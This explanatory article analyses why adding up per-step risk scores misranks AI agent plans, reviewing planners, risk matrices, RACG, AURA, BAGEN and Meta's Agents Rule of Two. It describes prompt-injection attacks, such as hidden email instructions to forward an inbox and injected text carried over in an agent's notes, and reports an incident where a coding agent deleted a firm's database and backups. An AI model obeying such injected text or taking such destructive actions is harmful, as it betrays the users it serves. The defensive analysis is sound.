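# Ranking AI agent plans by summed risk when harms depend on combinations of steps

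## How a plan is scored by adding up its steps

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as searching files, running commands, sending messages or spending money. Many agents write out the actions they intend to take before acting, and either the agent or other software compares several of these plans and picks one. The usual method, borrowed from route-finding, assigns each action a penalty, adds up the penalties in each plan, and prefers the plan with the smallest total.

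Adding up a plan's steps is generally reasonable when the total is in dollars or minutes. Designers of agents also do this for risk, scoring a plan's danger as the sum of the dangers of its steps. This works if each action is equally dangerous in every plan, but an action's danger often differs from one plan to another.

A *plan* is an ordered sequence of actions that an agent proposes before carrying any of them out, and a *step* is one action in the plan, such as a tool call (a request from the model to an outside program). The preprint *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on plans of this kind. The model receives a request and a set of tools and returns, in a single pass, an outline of the work and a chain of tool calls, each with its arguments and a reason. The benchmark also tests step-wise planning, in which the model sees the results of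 earlier calls and chooses the next one to three actions. A scorer can add up the scores of all the steps before the agent acts only if the plan is complete.

The *additive score* of a plan is the total of one number per step. Its *joint harm* is the expected harm of the whole plan, carried out in its order: the harm of each way things could turn out, weighted by its probability. *Interaction* is the gap between the whole and its parts, the joint harm of a set of steps minus the sum of the harms each would do alone. For steps a₁ to aₙ, with c for the number attached to a step and H for expected harm:

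additive score = c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ)

interaction = H(a₁, …, aₙ) − [H(a₁) + … + H(aₙ)]

If each step is scored by the harm it would do alone, the interaction equals the plan's total harm minus the sum of the scores. The sum is therefore too low when the interaction is positive and too high when it is negative.

One might want such a sum to rank plans from least to most harmful, or to give an upper bound on each plan's harm. A score that overstates every plan's harm, but by different amounts, gives a valid bound and can still put the plans in the wrong order.

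### Three plans for one database

Suppose a company wants its agent to move its customer database to new software (a migration) and get more free disk space by Friday. The agent can get the space by deleting old backups, which costs $100, or by renting it, which costs $500. The migration fails 2% of the time. A failure costs $1,000 if there are backups to restore from and $500,000 if there are none.

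Someone who scores the steps one at a time will score the migration under ordinary conditions, with backups in place, at 2% of 1, or 0.02. The three plans then score as follows.

| Plan | Additive score | Joint harm | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, then migrate | 0.12 | 10.1 | 9.98 |
| Rent, then migrate | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Migrate, then delete | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |

The additive score ranks the two plans in the wrong order. It puts "delete, then migrate" well ahead of "rent, then migrate", but a failed migration causes a loss of 500 once the backups are gone, so a 2% chance of failure adds 10 to the expected loss. With 0.1 for the deletion, the total is 10.1, which is about 84 times the plan's additive score and nearly twenty times the expected loss of "rent, then migrate". The additive score therefore doesn't bound the harm of "delete, then migrate" either.

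The reversal does not require extreme numbers. With the other values fixed, it happens whenever the loss from a failure without backups exceeds 21. If that loss stays at 500 and the migration is made more reliable, renting remains the better plan until the chance of failure drops below about 0.08%, or one in 1,250.

The third plan has the same steps as the first and therefore the same sum. Its true risk is 0.12, because the company deletes its backups only after the migration and can restore from them if the migration fails. The scores for the individual steps are correct, at 0.1 for deleting the backups and 0.02 for migrating, so the error comes from adding them.

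### How a planner searches with a sum

Software that chooses plans by cost is much older than language models. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes a system that won a track of the 2008 International Planning Competition, and it uses the standard definitions. A *state* gives a value to each of a finite set of variables. An action has a precondition, which determines the states in which it applies, and effects, which change some of the values. A cost function assigns each action a non-negative whole number. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, which is the original form of an additive score.

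Planning then becomes a search for a route through a graph. Each state is a point, each action is an edge from one point to another with a score attached, and a plan is a route. The state is all that the planner retains of the *history*, meaning everything the agent has done and observed before the present step, so the planner can't distinguish between two histories that end in the same state.

*Uniform-cost search* finds the lowest-cost route. Helmert's (2019) lecture slides, *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, give the procedure. The program keeps a queue of unfinished routes, ordered by their cost so far, and a list of states it has already processed. It takes the lowest-cost route off the queue. If the route ends in a state on the list, the program discards the route. Otherwise it adds the state to the list and checks whether it is a goal. If it is, the search ends; if not, the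 program extends the route by each possible action, puts the extensions on the queue, and repeats the process. The goal check has to wait until a route comes off the queue, because the queue may still hold a lower-cost route to the goal. Felner (2011), in *Dijkstra's Algorithm versus Uniform Cost Search or a Case Against Dijkstra's Algorithm*, calls uniform-cost search logically equivalent to Dijkstra's algorithm and argues that universities should teach only uniform-cost search, because it is simpler and uses less memory.

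A planner avoids most of the work by discarding routes, since it would otherwise have to list every route from start to goal and add up each one. Suppose two routes lead to the same state, one at a cost of 3 and the other at 5. Whatever the agent does next adds the same cost x to both, and 3 + x is less than 5 + x, so the planner can drop the second route without looking further. Edelkamp, Jabbar and Lluch Lafuente (2005), in *Cost-Algebraic Heuristic Search*, call the property this argument needs *isotone*, meaning that a ≤ b implies a + c ≤ b + c. They show that addition isn't the only operation with this property. Multiplying probabilities has it too, so the same search can find the route with the best chance that every step works. In uniform-cost search, the first route to a given state that comes off the queue is always the lowest-cost one, so the program can discard all later arrivals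 without examining them, as artint.info's *Pruning the Search Space* explains.

The weak point is "the same for both". Suppose the state in the database example records two facts, whether there is disk space and whether the database has moved. The search starts with neither true and queues three one-step routes: migrate at 0.02, delete at 0.1 and rent at 0.5. It takes "migrate" and queues "migrate, then delete" at 0.12 and "migrate, then rent" at 0.52. Next it takes "delete" and queues "delete, then migrate", also at 0.12. Two finished plans are tied at the head of the queue, and the program returns whichever one its tie-breaking rule favours, although the actual risk is 0.12 for one and 10.1 for the other.

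Now suppose that the migration cannot start until there is free space. The tie disappears, and the search returns "delete, then migrate". Even if the search had continued, the program would have discarded the rental route because it reaches a state already covered, "space available, database not moved", with a higher total. But the program is treating two different states as the same, since the backups still exist after renting space but not after deleting them.

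Road planners meet the same difficulty. In a network with fixed costs, any segment of a shortest path is itself a shortest path between its endpoints. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) presents this as Bellman's principle, using the same swapping argument as above. The principle fails when a road's cost depends on when the driver reaches it, a case that *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) uses to teach students the limits of the method. Suppose one road takes one dollar's worth of petrol and reaches a bridge at 8:50, when the toll is six dollars, while a longer road takes three dollars' worth and reaches it at 9:05, when the toll is two. The first road is the cheaper way to the bridge, but with the toll it comes to seven dollars, against five for the longer road. *Generic Dijkstra* (2022) points out that the standard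 Dijkstra algorithm cannot solve the problem when the principle fails. *Efficient motion planning for problems lacking optimal substructure* (2017) treats a case where the quantity being minimized concerns risk, with safe and risky regions for a moving robot. The planner must then keep, for each point, every path that could still be the start of the best one, which can be a lot of paths.

A planner can also assign the same action different costs in different states. *Planning with Dynamically Estimated Action Costs* (2022) defines cost as a function of both state and action, but notes that in practice researchers almost always let it depend on the action alone. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) describes the usual workaround, which is to make several copies of an action, each with its own fixed cost. In the example, these would be "migrate with backups"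 at 0.02 and "migrate without backups" at 10, and the state would need a third fact, whether the backups exist. With that fact included, uniform-cost search correctly returns "migrate, then delete" at 0.12 when either order is allowed, and "rent, then migrate" at 0.52 when the space has to come first. So a sum over steps can be exact, provided that somebody knew beforehand that backups affect the cost of a migration.

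### A penalty or a limit

Minimising risk and nothing else is no use to anyone, since the plan of doing nothing would usually win. A planner has to set risk against what the plan achieves, and there are two common ways of doing it. With V for a plan's value, R for its total risk, λ for a chosen weight and B for a chosen limit:

- penalty: choose the plan with the highest V − λR
- budget: choose the plan with the highest V among those with R ≤ B

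A budget on total risk can select a plan that no penalty on risk would select. Suppose a cautious plan has value 10 and risk 1, a middling plan has value 13 and risk 3, and a bold plan has value 30 and risk 12. Under a risk budget of 4, the middling plan wins because the bold plan is over the limit and the cautious plan is worth less. Under a penalty that subtracts λ times the risk from the value, the middling plan never wins, because it beats the cautious plan only if λ is below 1.5 and the bold plan only if λ is above about 1.9. As λ rises, the choice switches directly from the bold plan to the cautious one.

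The two rules also fail in different ways. Under a penalty, a plan can score well however risky it is, as long as its value is large enough. A *risk budget*, an upper limit on the total risk that a plan or a group of agents may take on, prevents this, but it only checks whether a plan is within the limit. If the limit is 4, a plan with a risk of 4.1 is rejected however useful it is, and one with a risk of 3.9 is treated the same as one with no risk. Edelkamp and colleagues also object that weighted sums of several criteria lose information, because they merge features "for which merging does not make sense".

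Classical planners have long used budgets. *Answer Set Planning Under Action Costs* (2011) calls a plan admissible with respect to a cost c if its total cost is at most c, and recommends this approach when the best plan is hard to compute and staying within the limit is good enough. But limiting one quantity makes it harder to optimize another. Under the dominance rule in *Enhanced Methods for the Weight Constrained Shortest Path Problem* (2022), a planner seeking the lowest-cost route within a weight limit may drop a route to a state only if another route to that state is at least as good on both cost and weight. If the weight is risk, the planner has to keep both a low-cost, risky route and a high-cost, safe one, because it is not yet clear how much of the risk budget the rest of the route will need.

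*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint, presents INTENT, a system that checks an agent's paid tool calls against a budget. Before each call, INTENT simulates an ideal run in which every tool works as intended, to reveal the plan the agent is following. It adds up the estimated costs of the steps in that plan and multiplies the total by a factor γ. The call goes through only if the agent can afford it now and the adjusted total fits within the remaining budget. The total measures spending, and γ adjusts it for the risk of running out of money.

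Most work on the costs of agents' plans is about resource use. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) lists the costs of planning as tokens (the units of text that a model processes), delay, tool calls, interactions with the environment and communication overhead. *Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (2026) describes a system in which several workers draft candidate plans in parallel. The system estimates each draft's cost and checks its validity in the same pass, drops invalid drafts early, and runs the plan with the lowest estimated cost. In the paper's example, one draft makes no calls to the language model and another makes one. The system rejects the first because its steps don't fit together, and picks a third draft.

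Quantities like these naturally add, or nearly do. Two five-dollar purchases cost ten dollars in either order, discounts aside. Minutes add if the steps run one after another but overlap if they run at the same time. Later steps don't change what the agent has already spent, but they can change a risk, because a risk concerns what may happen next. For example, nearly all of the 0.1 in harm from deleting the backups has occurred by the time the agent moves on, but the 10 arises only when it starts the migration.

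### Averages and tails

All the harms so far have been expected harms, which are averages over what might happen. An average can hide a rare disaster, so financial risk managers use two other measures, which some agent designers have borrowed.

Suppose a plan has ten equally likely outcomes, with losses of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 5 and 40. The average loss is 4.8. *Value-at-risk* is the loss that is not exceeded with a stated probability. At 80% it is 2, because eight of the ten outcomes have a loss of 2 or less. *Expected shortfall*, also known as conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of outcomes. For the worst 20%, it is the average of 5 and 40, which is 22.5. If the worst loss were 400 instead of 40, the value-at-risk at 80% would still be 2, because it doesn't depend on how large the losses above it are, but the expected shortfall would rise to 202.5.

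Value-at-risk and expected shortfall don't add up across steps the way expected losses do. Expected losses add even when failures are linked, as long as each figure is the loss the step causes within this plan, with all the other steps in place. (The figure of 0.02 for a migration broke this condition because it assumed there were backups.) Values-at-risk may not add even when this condition holds. Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes, and one step loses 10 in the first two while another loses 10 in the third and fourth. Each step has a value-at-risk of 0 at 80%, so the sum is 0, but the plan loses 10 in four of the ten outcomes, so its value-at-risk at 80% is 10. A sum of values-at-risk can therefore be lower than the plan's value-at-risk. A sum of expected shortfalls is an upper bound on the plan's expected shortfall, though often a loose one. In this example, each step has an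 expected shortfall of 10, so the sum is 20, while the plan's expected shortfall is 10.

### Four ways for the sum to go wrong

Two steps can do more harm together than the sum of the harm each does alone. Opening a database to the internet does little harm if a password still protects it, and removing the password does little harm if only the office network can reach the database. An agent that does both, in either order, exposes all the data. The interaction between the steps is positive, so the additive score is too low, possibly by a very large factor.

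Conversely, adding up the steps overestimates the harm when two steps cause the same harm. If an agent publishes a confidential customer list on a public page, the company might lose 100. Publishing the list on a second page adds almost no harm but raises the additive score to 200. That score is a valid upper bound on the harm, but it can still rank plans wrongly. A plan that publishes a different file once, at a loss of 150, scores lower even though it does more damage, and a planner that checks only for underestimates will miss this error.

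Third, addition ignores the order of steps. If an agent encrypts a file and then emails it, only someone with the key can read what was sent. If it emails the file first and encrypts its own copy afterwards, the readable version is already out. Both plans contain the same steps, so adding up fixed risk scores for each step gives them the same total. Language models do get order wrong. Sun and colleagues found logic errors, which include illogical ordering, missing prerequisites and invalid causal dependencies, in 6.3% of GPT-5's complete plans and 36.4% of GPT-4o's. These rates are a rough guide at best, because both models are now old, another language model did the judging, and the category covers more than order.

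The last is a shared cause, which makes many steps fail together. An agent sends ten invoices, each with a 10% chance of a wrong price and a loss of 1 if the price is wrong. The expected loss is 1. That holds if the mistakes are independent, and it holds equally if all ten invoices draw on one price list that has a 10% chance of being out of date. But in the first case, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion, and in the second it is one in ten. The value-at-risk at 95% is 3 with independent mistakes and 10 with the shared list. (Adding the ten failure probabilities still gives a valid ceiling on the chance of at least one wrong invoice, a rule with the name *union bound*, but here the ceiling is 100%.)

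A shared cause can also raise the expected loss if the serious damage comes only when several things fail at once. Suppose a company loses 500 if its database and backup are both destroyed, and each has a 1% chance of being destroyed. If the two fail independently, the expected loss is 0.05. If they sit on the same disk and are always destroyed together, it is 5, a hundred times as much.

PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, ran into something close to this on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, said in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* that a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the firm's production database and its backups with a single call to the firm's cloud provider. Crane is also the source for a detail in Jacobs (2026), *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*: the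 backups, which were meant to protect the firm against losing its database, were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one call could destroy both. The firm could still restore from a copy made three months earlier, so according to Jacobs only newer records were permanently lost.

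## A tool planner that gives risky steps penalty points

Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG) is a planner for AI agents that adds up costs and risk penalties step by step. The preprint *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes it as a defence against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email. An agent that only has to summarise an email doesn't need tools for sending or deleting messages, and if it has them, a hidden instruction may get it to use them. Before each step, RACG therefore chooses which tools the agent can see, on the assumption that the surrounding software rejects calls to any other tool.

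### How RACG scores a path

Each tool has a record of the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its cost, its risk level and any authorisation it needs. The state is a set of facts, such as "recipient confirmed", and the score of a path of tools to the goal is

score = sum of tool costs + λ × sum of risk penalties

where λ is a weight that the operator chooses. The penalty is 0 for low risk, 1 for medium and 4 for high. Low-risk tools only read or summarise. Medium-risk tools make reversible changes, such as moving a file. High-risk tools do something irreversible, visible to outsiders or involving a transfer of money. Every tool costs 1 in the experiments, so with λ at 2, a low-risk step scores 1, a medium one 3 and a high one 9. Replying to an email by searching, reading, drafting and sending comes to 1 + 1 + 3 + 9 = 14.

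RACG finds the path with the lowest score and selects the tools at its start that the agent could run now. It removes any medium- or high-risk tool that lacks the authorisation it needs and shows the agent the rest. If no tools remain, it shows the lowest-risk tool that could supply the missing authorisation, for example by asking the user to confirm a recipient. If no trusted tool can supply it, RACG blocks the action and asks for outside help. It repeats this process before every step.

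### One irreversible step against several reversible ones

Iyer and Babu want the planner never to choose one irreversible action over a short chain of reversible ones. How short the chain has to be depends on λ:

| Path | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One high-risk step | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| Two medium-risk steps | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Three medium-risk steps | 4.5 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
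| Four medium-risk steps | 6 | 8 | 12 | 20 |

With λ at 1, the planner ranks two medium steps ahead of one high step but ranks three medium steps behind it, so it would delete a file permanently rather than make three changes that it could undo. The paper tries values of λ from 0 to 4 and uses 2 by default. At 2, three medium steps tie with the high step and four rank behind it. Raising λ further doesn't change the ranking of the four, because their penalties total 4λ, the same as the high step's, and running them adds three more units than running the high step.

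According to the paper's formula, the planner chooses a longer, safer path when the weight exceeds the difference in length divided by 4. If the safer path has five extra steps, the weight must exceed 5/4, or 1.25. The formula assumes that the safer path has no medium-risk steps. If it has m of them, the divisor is 4 − m, which is zero when m = 4.

Iyer and Babu also say that the exact penalty for high risk isn't important, since changing λ can make up for a change in the penalty. This is true if the alternative has only low-risk steps, which have no penalty, but not if it has medium-risk steps, because λ multiplies their penalties too. If the high-risk penalty were 3, the planner would choose one high-risk step over three medium-risk steps at every value of λ. If it were 5, the planner would choose the three medium-risk steps whenever λ was above 1.

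### Turning labels into numbers

"Low", "medium" and "high" only give an order. The penalties 0, 1 and 4 preserve that order, but so do 0, 1 and 10, or 0, 3 and 4. All three sets rank single steps the same way, but they can rank plans differently when the penalties are summed. With λ at 1 and a high penalty of 10, one high step scores 11 and ranks worse than three medium steps, which score 6. With a high penalty of 4, the ranking is reversed.

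Adding the penalties therefore assumes that one high-risk step is as bad as four medium-risk ones, and that all steps with the same label are equally bad. The labels don't support either assumption. Emailing a colleague and transferring a company's savings are both high-risk in RACG, so each gets 4 points. Other designers use different ratios. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), a medium-risk call scores 0.3 to 0.6 and a high-risk one 0.6 to 0.85, so a high score is always less than three times a medium one.

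Risk managers had this problem long before AI agents existed. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes an engineering method that ranks the severity of failures from 1 to 10, from annoyances to safety failures, and then multiplies the ranks by other ratings. It also uses a risk matrix from a US military standard to show that ratings can put two events in the opposite order from their actual risks. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) noted that such matrices were popular in fields from highway construction to terrorism analysis, although little research had tested whether they improved decisions. CERT/CC's *representing information*, which covers the handling of software vulnerabilities, avoids an unjustified shift to calculation by keeping both inputs and outputs qualitative.

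A planner could also compare labels without adding them, by choosing the path with the fewest high-risk steps and using medium-risk steps only to break ties. This rule assumes that no number of medium harms outweighs a high one, so the planner would take a thousand medium-risk steps reorganising files to avoid sending one high-risk email. On short paths, a large enough penalty for high-risk steps has the same effect. With λ at 2 and at most six steps, a penalty of 9 is enough, since one high-risk step then scores 19 and six medium-risk steps score 18.

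Cautious labelling doesn't solve the problem either. Two annotators labelled RACG's tools independently and took the higher label wherever they disagreed. Too high a label raises a plan's sum, although Iyer and Babu argue that it only adds an authorisation check. With λ at 2, four harmless steps score 4 if they are labelled "low" and 12 if they are labelled "medium". In the second case, the planner prefers a single irreversible step, which scores 9.

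### What the experiment measured

Iyer and Babu tested RACG on RiskGate, a benchmark they built with 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. Of its 182 tasks, 80 tempt the agent with a risky tool that it isn't yet authorised to use. They wrote three injected instructions for each of the 80, making 240 attacks per method. The agent was a simple program that always followed an injected instruction if it could see the tool, which is the worst case for a defence.

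| Which tools the agent sees | Unauthorised risky tools shown per task | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 76.16 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 5.51 | 100% |
| Those it could run now | 3.11 | 75% |
| The next on the shortest path | 0.11 | 25% |
| RACG, λ = 2 | 0 | 0% |

The agent completed every task under all five methods. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier, then replaced the simple program. Each made the attacker's call in 25% of attacks under the shortest-path method and in none under RACG.

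These results barely test the summed risk score. RACG showed no unauthorised tool and stopped every attack at every weight, including 0, where the risk penalties have no effect, so the protection comes from the authorisation check. The weight did affect how many tasks the agent completed. At 0.5 it completed 89%, because the planner chose risky shortcuts that the check then blocked, and from 1 upwards it completed all of them. The benchmark counts tool calls and doesn't measure harm, so it can't show whether a path with a lower score is less harmful.

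The protection also depends on where the authorisations come from. When Iyer and Babu let injected text forge an authorisation, 25% of attacks succeeded under RACG as well. The figure is 25% because they designed 20 of the 80 tasks to contain a risky shortcut. They had not yet tested the method on a benchmark that somebody else wrote.

### Danger that no single tool carries

Iyer and Babu acknowledge that a tool that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with others. They say their per-tool risk levels miss this, and they leave it to future work. In the backup-and-migration example, deleting the backups is high-risk because it is irreversible, and renting storage is high-risk because it spends money. RACG would therefore give the two plans the same score.

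The authorisation check can't easily fill this gap, because steps in RACG only add facts to the state and never remove any. If a designer required the fact "backups exist" before a migration, that fact would still be on record after the agent had deleted the backups.

Other tool-selection methods share this limitation. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) ranks each tool by its relevance to the request minus a weighted risk score that depends only on the tool. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) argues that any system where agents chain tool calls has the same limitation if it evaluates each tool's policy in isolation. It proposes merging the policies of all tools in a session into one set of controls.

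### When harmless tools outweigh a dangerous one

RACG gives low-risk tools a penalty of zero, so using more of them doesn't raise a path's risk. If each had even a small positive penalty, enough of them would outweigh a dangerous tool. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a preprint about AI agents in banks, calls this the dominance problem. The same arithmetic applies there, although its scores rank agents by the tools available to them, used or not, rather than ranking plans.

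They rate an agent's potential impact I from 1 to 10 and its autonomy A from 1 to 5. A tool that only reads internal data has weight 0.5, one that reads external data 1, one that makes reversible changes 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes, such as executing trades, 5. The simple score is

R = I × A + sum of tool weights

Twelve read-only internal tools add 6 to this score, while one trade-execution tool adds 5. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of a document indexer with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Its simple score is 2 + 30 = 32, and 30 of those points come from tools that can't change anything.

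Their replacement caps the tool total at 20 and blends it with the other term:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × min(sum of tool weights, 20)

The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or above are in Tier 1, the riskiest tier. Those that score from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. The indexer now scores 1.2 + 8 = 9.2, which puts it in Tier 3. Since tools can add at most 8 points, they can't move an agent out of Tier 3 on their own.

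Narayanan and Nagaraj make the stronger claim that the number of tools can never raise an agent's tier, but their formula doesn't support it. An agent with I × A = 20 scores 12 without tools, which puts it in Tier 3, and 20 with forty read-only tools, which puts it in Tier 2. In their simulated inventory of 17 agents, the "capital reporter" gets 24 points from impact and autonomy and 5 from tools. Its total of 29 puts it in Tier 1, which it wouldn't reach without the tool points, and 25 read-only tools would have given it the same 5 points.

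Even with the cap, the tool totals are also in an odd order. The indexer has the maximum of 20, and the agent that executes trades has 13. If the bank gave the indexer a tool for wire transfers, its tool total would stay at 20, and its score would rise only if someone raised its impact or autonomy rating. The cap limits how much a bad sum can distort the final score, but the sum is still a poor measure of what the tools can do.

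### A score for one action at a time

AURA is a scoring framework from two researchers at the University of Exeter, Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*. It adds up several kinds of risk within a single action. A language model, with human help where needed, rates the action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy, consent and reversibility, in each relevant context. The action's *gamma score* is

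γ = Σ_d u_d × (Σ_c p_{c|d} × s_{c,d})

Here s_{c,d} is the rating on dimension d in context c, p_{c|d} is the weight of that context within the dimension, and u_d is the weight of the dimension. The context weights within each dimension add up to 1. Dividing γ by the total of the dimension weights gives a weighted average, and multiplying by 100 puts it on a scale from 0 to 100. In the sample policy, the agent may go ahead with actions that score below 30, must take precautions for those that score from 30 to 60, and refers those with higher scores to a human. Satta Chiris and Mishra illustrate this with a web agent about to submit personal data on an untrusted site. The action scores 58, so the agent must first confirm the email address and verify the user.

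An average can be low even when one rating is severe. With five equally weighted dimensions, one rating of 1 and four of 0.1 give a score of 28, low enough for automatic approval. AURA also computes the variance of the ratings to catch such cases, and its guidance is to review the outliers when the score is low but the variance is high. This works only if the approval rule uses the variance, which the sample policy's thresholds don't.

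AURA scores each action in a plan separately. Satta Chiris and Mishra mention using aggregated scores for monitoring but give no formula for combining them, so ten actions at 29 each would all go through. Unlike RACG's fixed labels, AURA's ratings can depend on context. An assessor that knows the backups are gone can rate the migration as more dangerous. The paper has no experiment showing how often an assessor would notice this.

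### Forecasting costs that really do add up

Tokens and money can be correctly added across steps, but a planner can still get the total wrong by misjudging the amounts. In the preprint *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can predict how much more they will use. They recorded an agent running a task without a budget limit, then replayed the recording up to each turn. At each turn, they asked the same model to estimate a range for the remaining use or say that it could no longer finish within budget. They asked after the run so that the tokens used for forecasting wouldn't count toward the total.

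The tests used five language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on four kinds of task, which were solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering questions by searching, fixing software bugs, and running a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage. On successful runs, the share of predicted ranges that contained the true remaining resource use varied from 0% for Qwen3-235B on the search task to 50.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the warehouse. Underestimates were more common than overestimates in all 20 pairings of model and task. Models that did better at a task didn't necessarily predict their resource use better. Opus had the highest success rate on the search task, at 75.8%, but its ranges were right 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

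The models were also slow to recognise failure. On runs that would fail, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping each run when the model first called the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The first stage of training raised a smaller model's accuracy at judging feasibility on the puzzle from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training, though, the ranges this model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted contained the true cost only 47% of the time.

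A consistent bias is worse for a sum than random error of the same size. Suppose a plan has 25 steps and the agent estimates that each will use 100 tokens. If the actual numbers vary independently around 100, with a typical error of 30, many errors cancel and the estimated total is typically off by about 150 tokens. If every step uses 130, no errors cancel and the estimated total is 750 tokens too low.

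## A rule that limits agents to two of three risky powers

Iyer and Babu left to future work the tools that become dangerous only in combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with one such combination by limiting what an agent can do in a single session, which lasts until the agent starts again with an empty context window (the text the model is working from). Meta wrote the rule for developers, to apply until they can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

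- untrusted input: it can process material from unknown parties, such as incoming emails or web pages
- sensitive access: it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- action: it can change state or communicate externally, for example by editing records or sending messages

An agent that needs all three powers shouldn't run on its own. At a minimum, Meta wants a person to approve its actions, or some other reliable way to check them.

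Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads a user's mail and writes replies. An attacker sends a spam email with a hidden instruction to forward the private contents of the inbox. Removing any one property stops the theft. If the bot reads mail only from trusted senders, the instruction never reaches it. If it works in a test environment, there is no private mail to steal. If it can send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, the stolen text doesn't reach the attacker.

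Other agents would give up different properties. A travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's private details, so a person confirms each booking or payment. A research assistant fills in forms on arbitrary websites, so it runs in an isolated browser without the user's logged-in accounts. A coding agent changes production systems, so it reads only material filtered by author.

Meta doesn't claim that an agent is safe if it follows the rule. The rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges, spam, help to attackers, or milder results of prompt injection such as misinformation in an answer. Meta also warns that approval fails if the user confirms without reading.

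### A harm that needs all three

Suppose the theft of the inbox does the user 100 units of harm and the attack always succeeds when it is possible. The three steps are reading the spam, searching the inbox and sending an email.

| Steps in the session | Loss from theft | Properties held |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0 | 1 |
| Any two | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 100 | 3 |

The three-way interaction between the steps is 100, and the interaction between every pair is 0. A tester who tried each step alone and then each pair would run six tests and record no loss. Any score that adds up those six results therefore gives the full plan a 0. Scoring the single steps and pairs more carefully would not reveal the three-way interaction.

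A budget can still enforce the rule if the agent gets one point for each property it holds and the limit is two points. The points measure harm poorly, since two points go with a loss of 0 and three with a loss of 100, but the limit blocks the harmful combination. A planner shouldn't use the points to choose between permitted plans, because differences below the limit don't reflect differences in harm.

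The scorer has to assign points to properties rather than steps. If the bot reads three newsletters, it has only untrusted input, but one point per reading would put it over the limit. Changing the number of points for each step doesn't help. If reading added no points, the search and the sending would have to exceed the limit by themselves to stop the theft, and the rule allows those two together. Reading must therefore add points, and then enough reading exceeds any limit. The scorer has to add points only for the first step that brings in a property, so it must record three yes-or-no facts about the session.

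Meta lets an agent exchange one property for another midway through a session. An agent that has browsed the web without access to private data may open internal systems if it first disables communication, and it must not switch back. If each property counts as one point, the agent gives up a point before it gains another. Untrusted input and sensitive access are harder to give up than communication, because what the agent has already read stays in its context window.

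Starting a new session resets the points to zero, which can let an attack through if the agent keeps notes. Suppose the bot reads spam in the morning, without access to the inbox, and copies the hidden instruction into its notes. In the afternoon, it reads those notes while it can access the inbox and send email. Each session appears to have only two properties, but the attack succeeds unless the designer counts the notes as untrusted input.

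### An objection to one of the pairs

Meta drew on an earlier warning by the software developer Simon Willison. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) told users to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and external communication, which together allow data theft. An injected instruction can also make an agent delete or alter things, so in *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's addition of state changes.

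Willison then objected to Meta's diagram, which originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm without any private data. He thought an exception for this pair would undermine the simplicity of the rule.

A points system could account for the exception. If untrusted input and action count for two points each, sensitive access counts for one, and the limit is three, then untrusted input with action exceeds the limit at four points, while the other two pairs stay within it at three. But developers would find a set of weights much harder to remember than "choose two".

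Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access covers any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without it can write and communicate only where it can't affect anything important to the user's security, such as inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label "safe" to "lower risk". This answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on how designers classify systems. If a designer overlooks that a public web form can place orders in the company's name, they will count two properties for an agent that has all three.

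It is also unclear whether prompt injection still justifies the restriction. In the same post, Willison described an October 2025 paper in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and broke through most of them more than 90% of the time. He took this as a strong argument for Meta's rule. Willison (2026) later quoted a test that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. He said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem for users of its coding agent, but remained cautious.

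If the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence, even though none succeeded. But they came from only 72 scenarios, so they weren't fully independent and the evidence is weaker than that. An attacker who sends ten thousand emails also doesn't need a high success rate. Still, if the rate is that low, the case for giving up useful agents is weaker than it was in 2025.

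### Two forbidden pairs that cross

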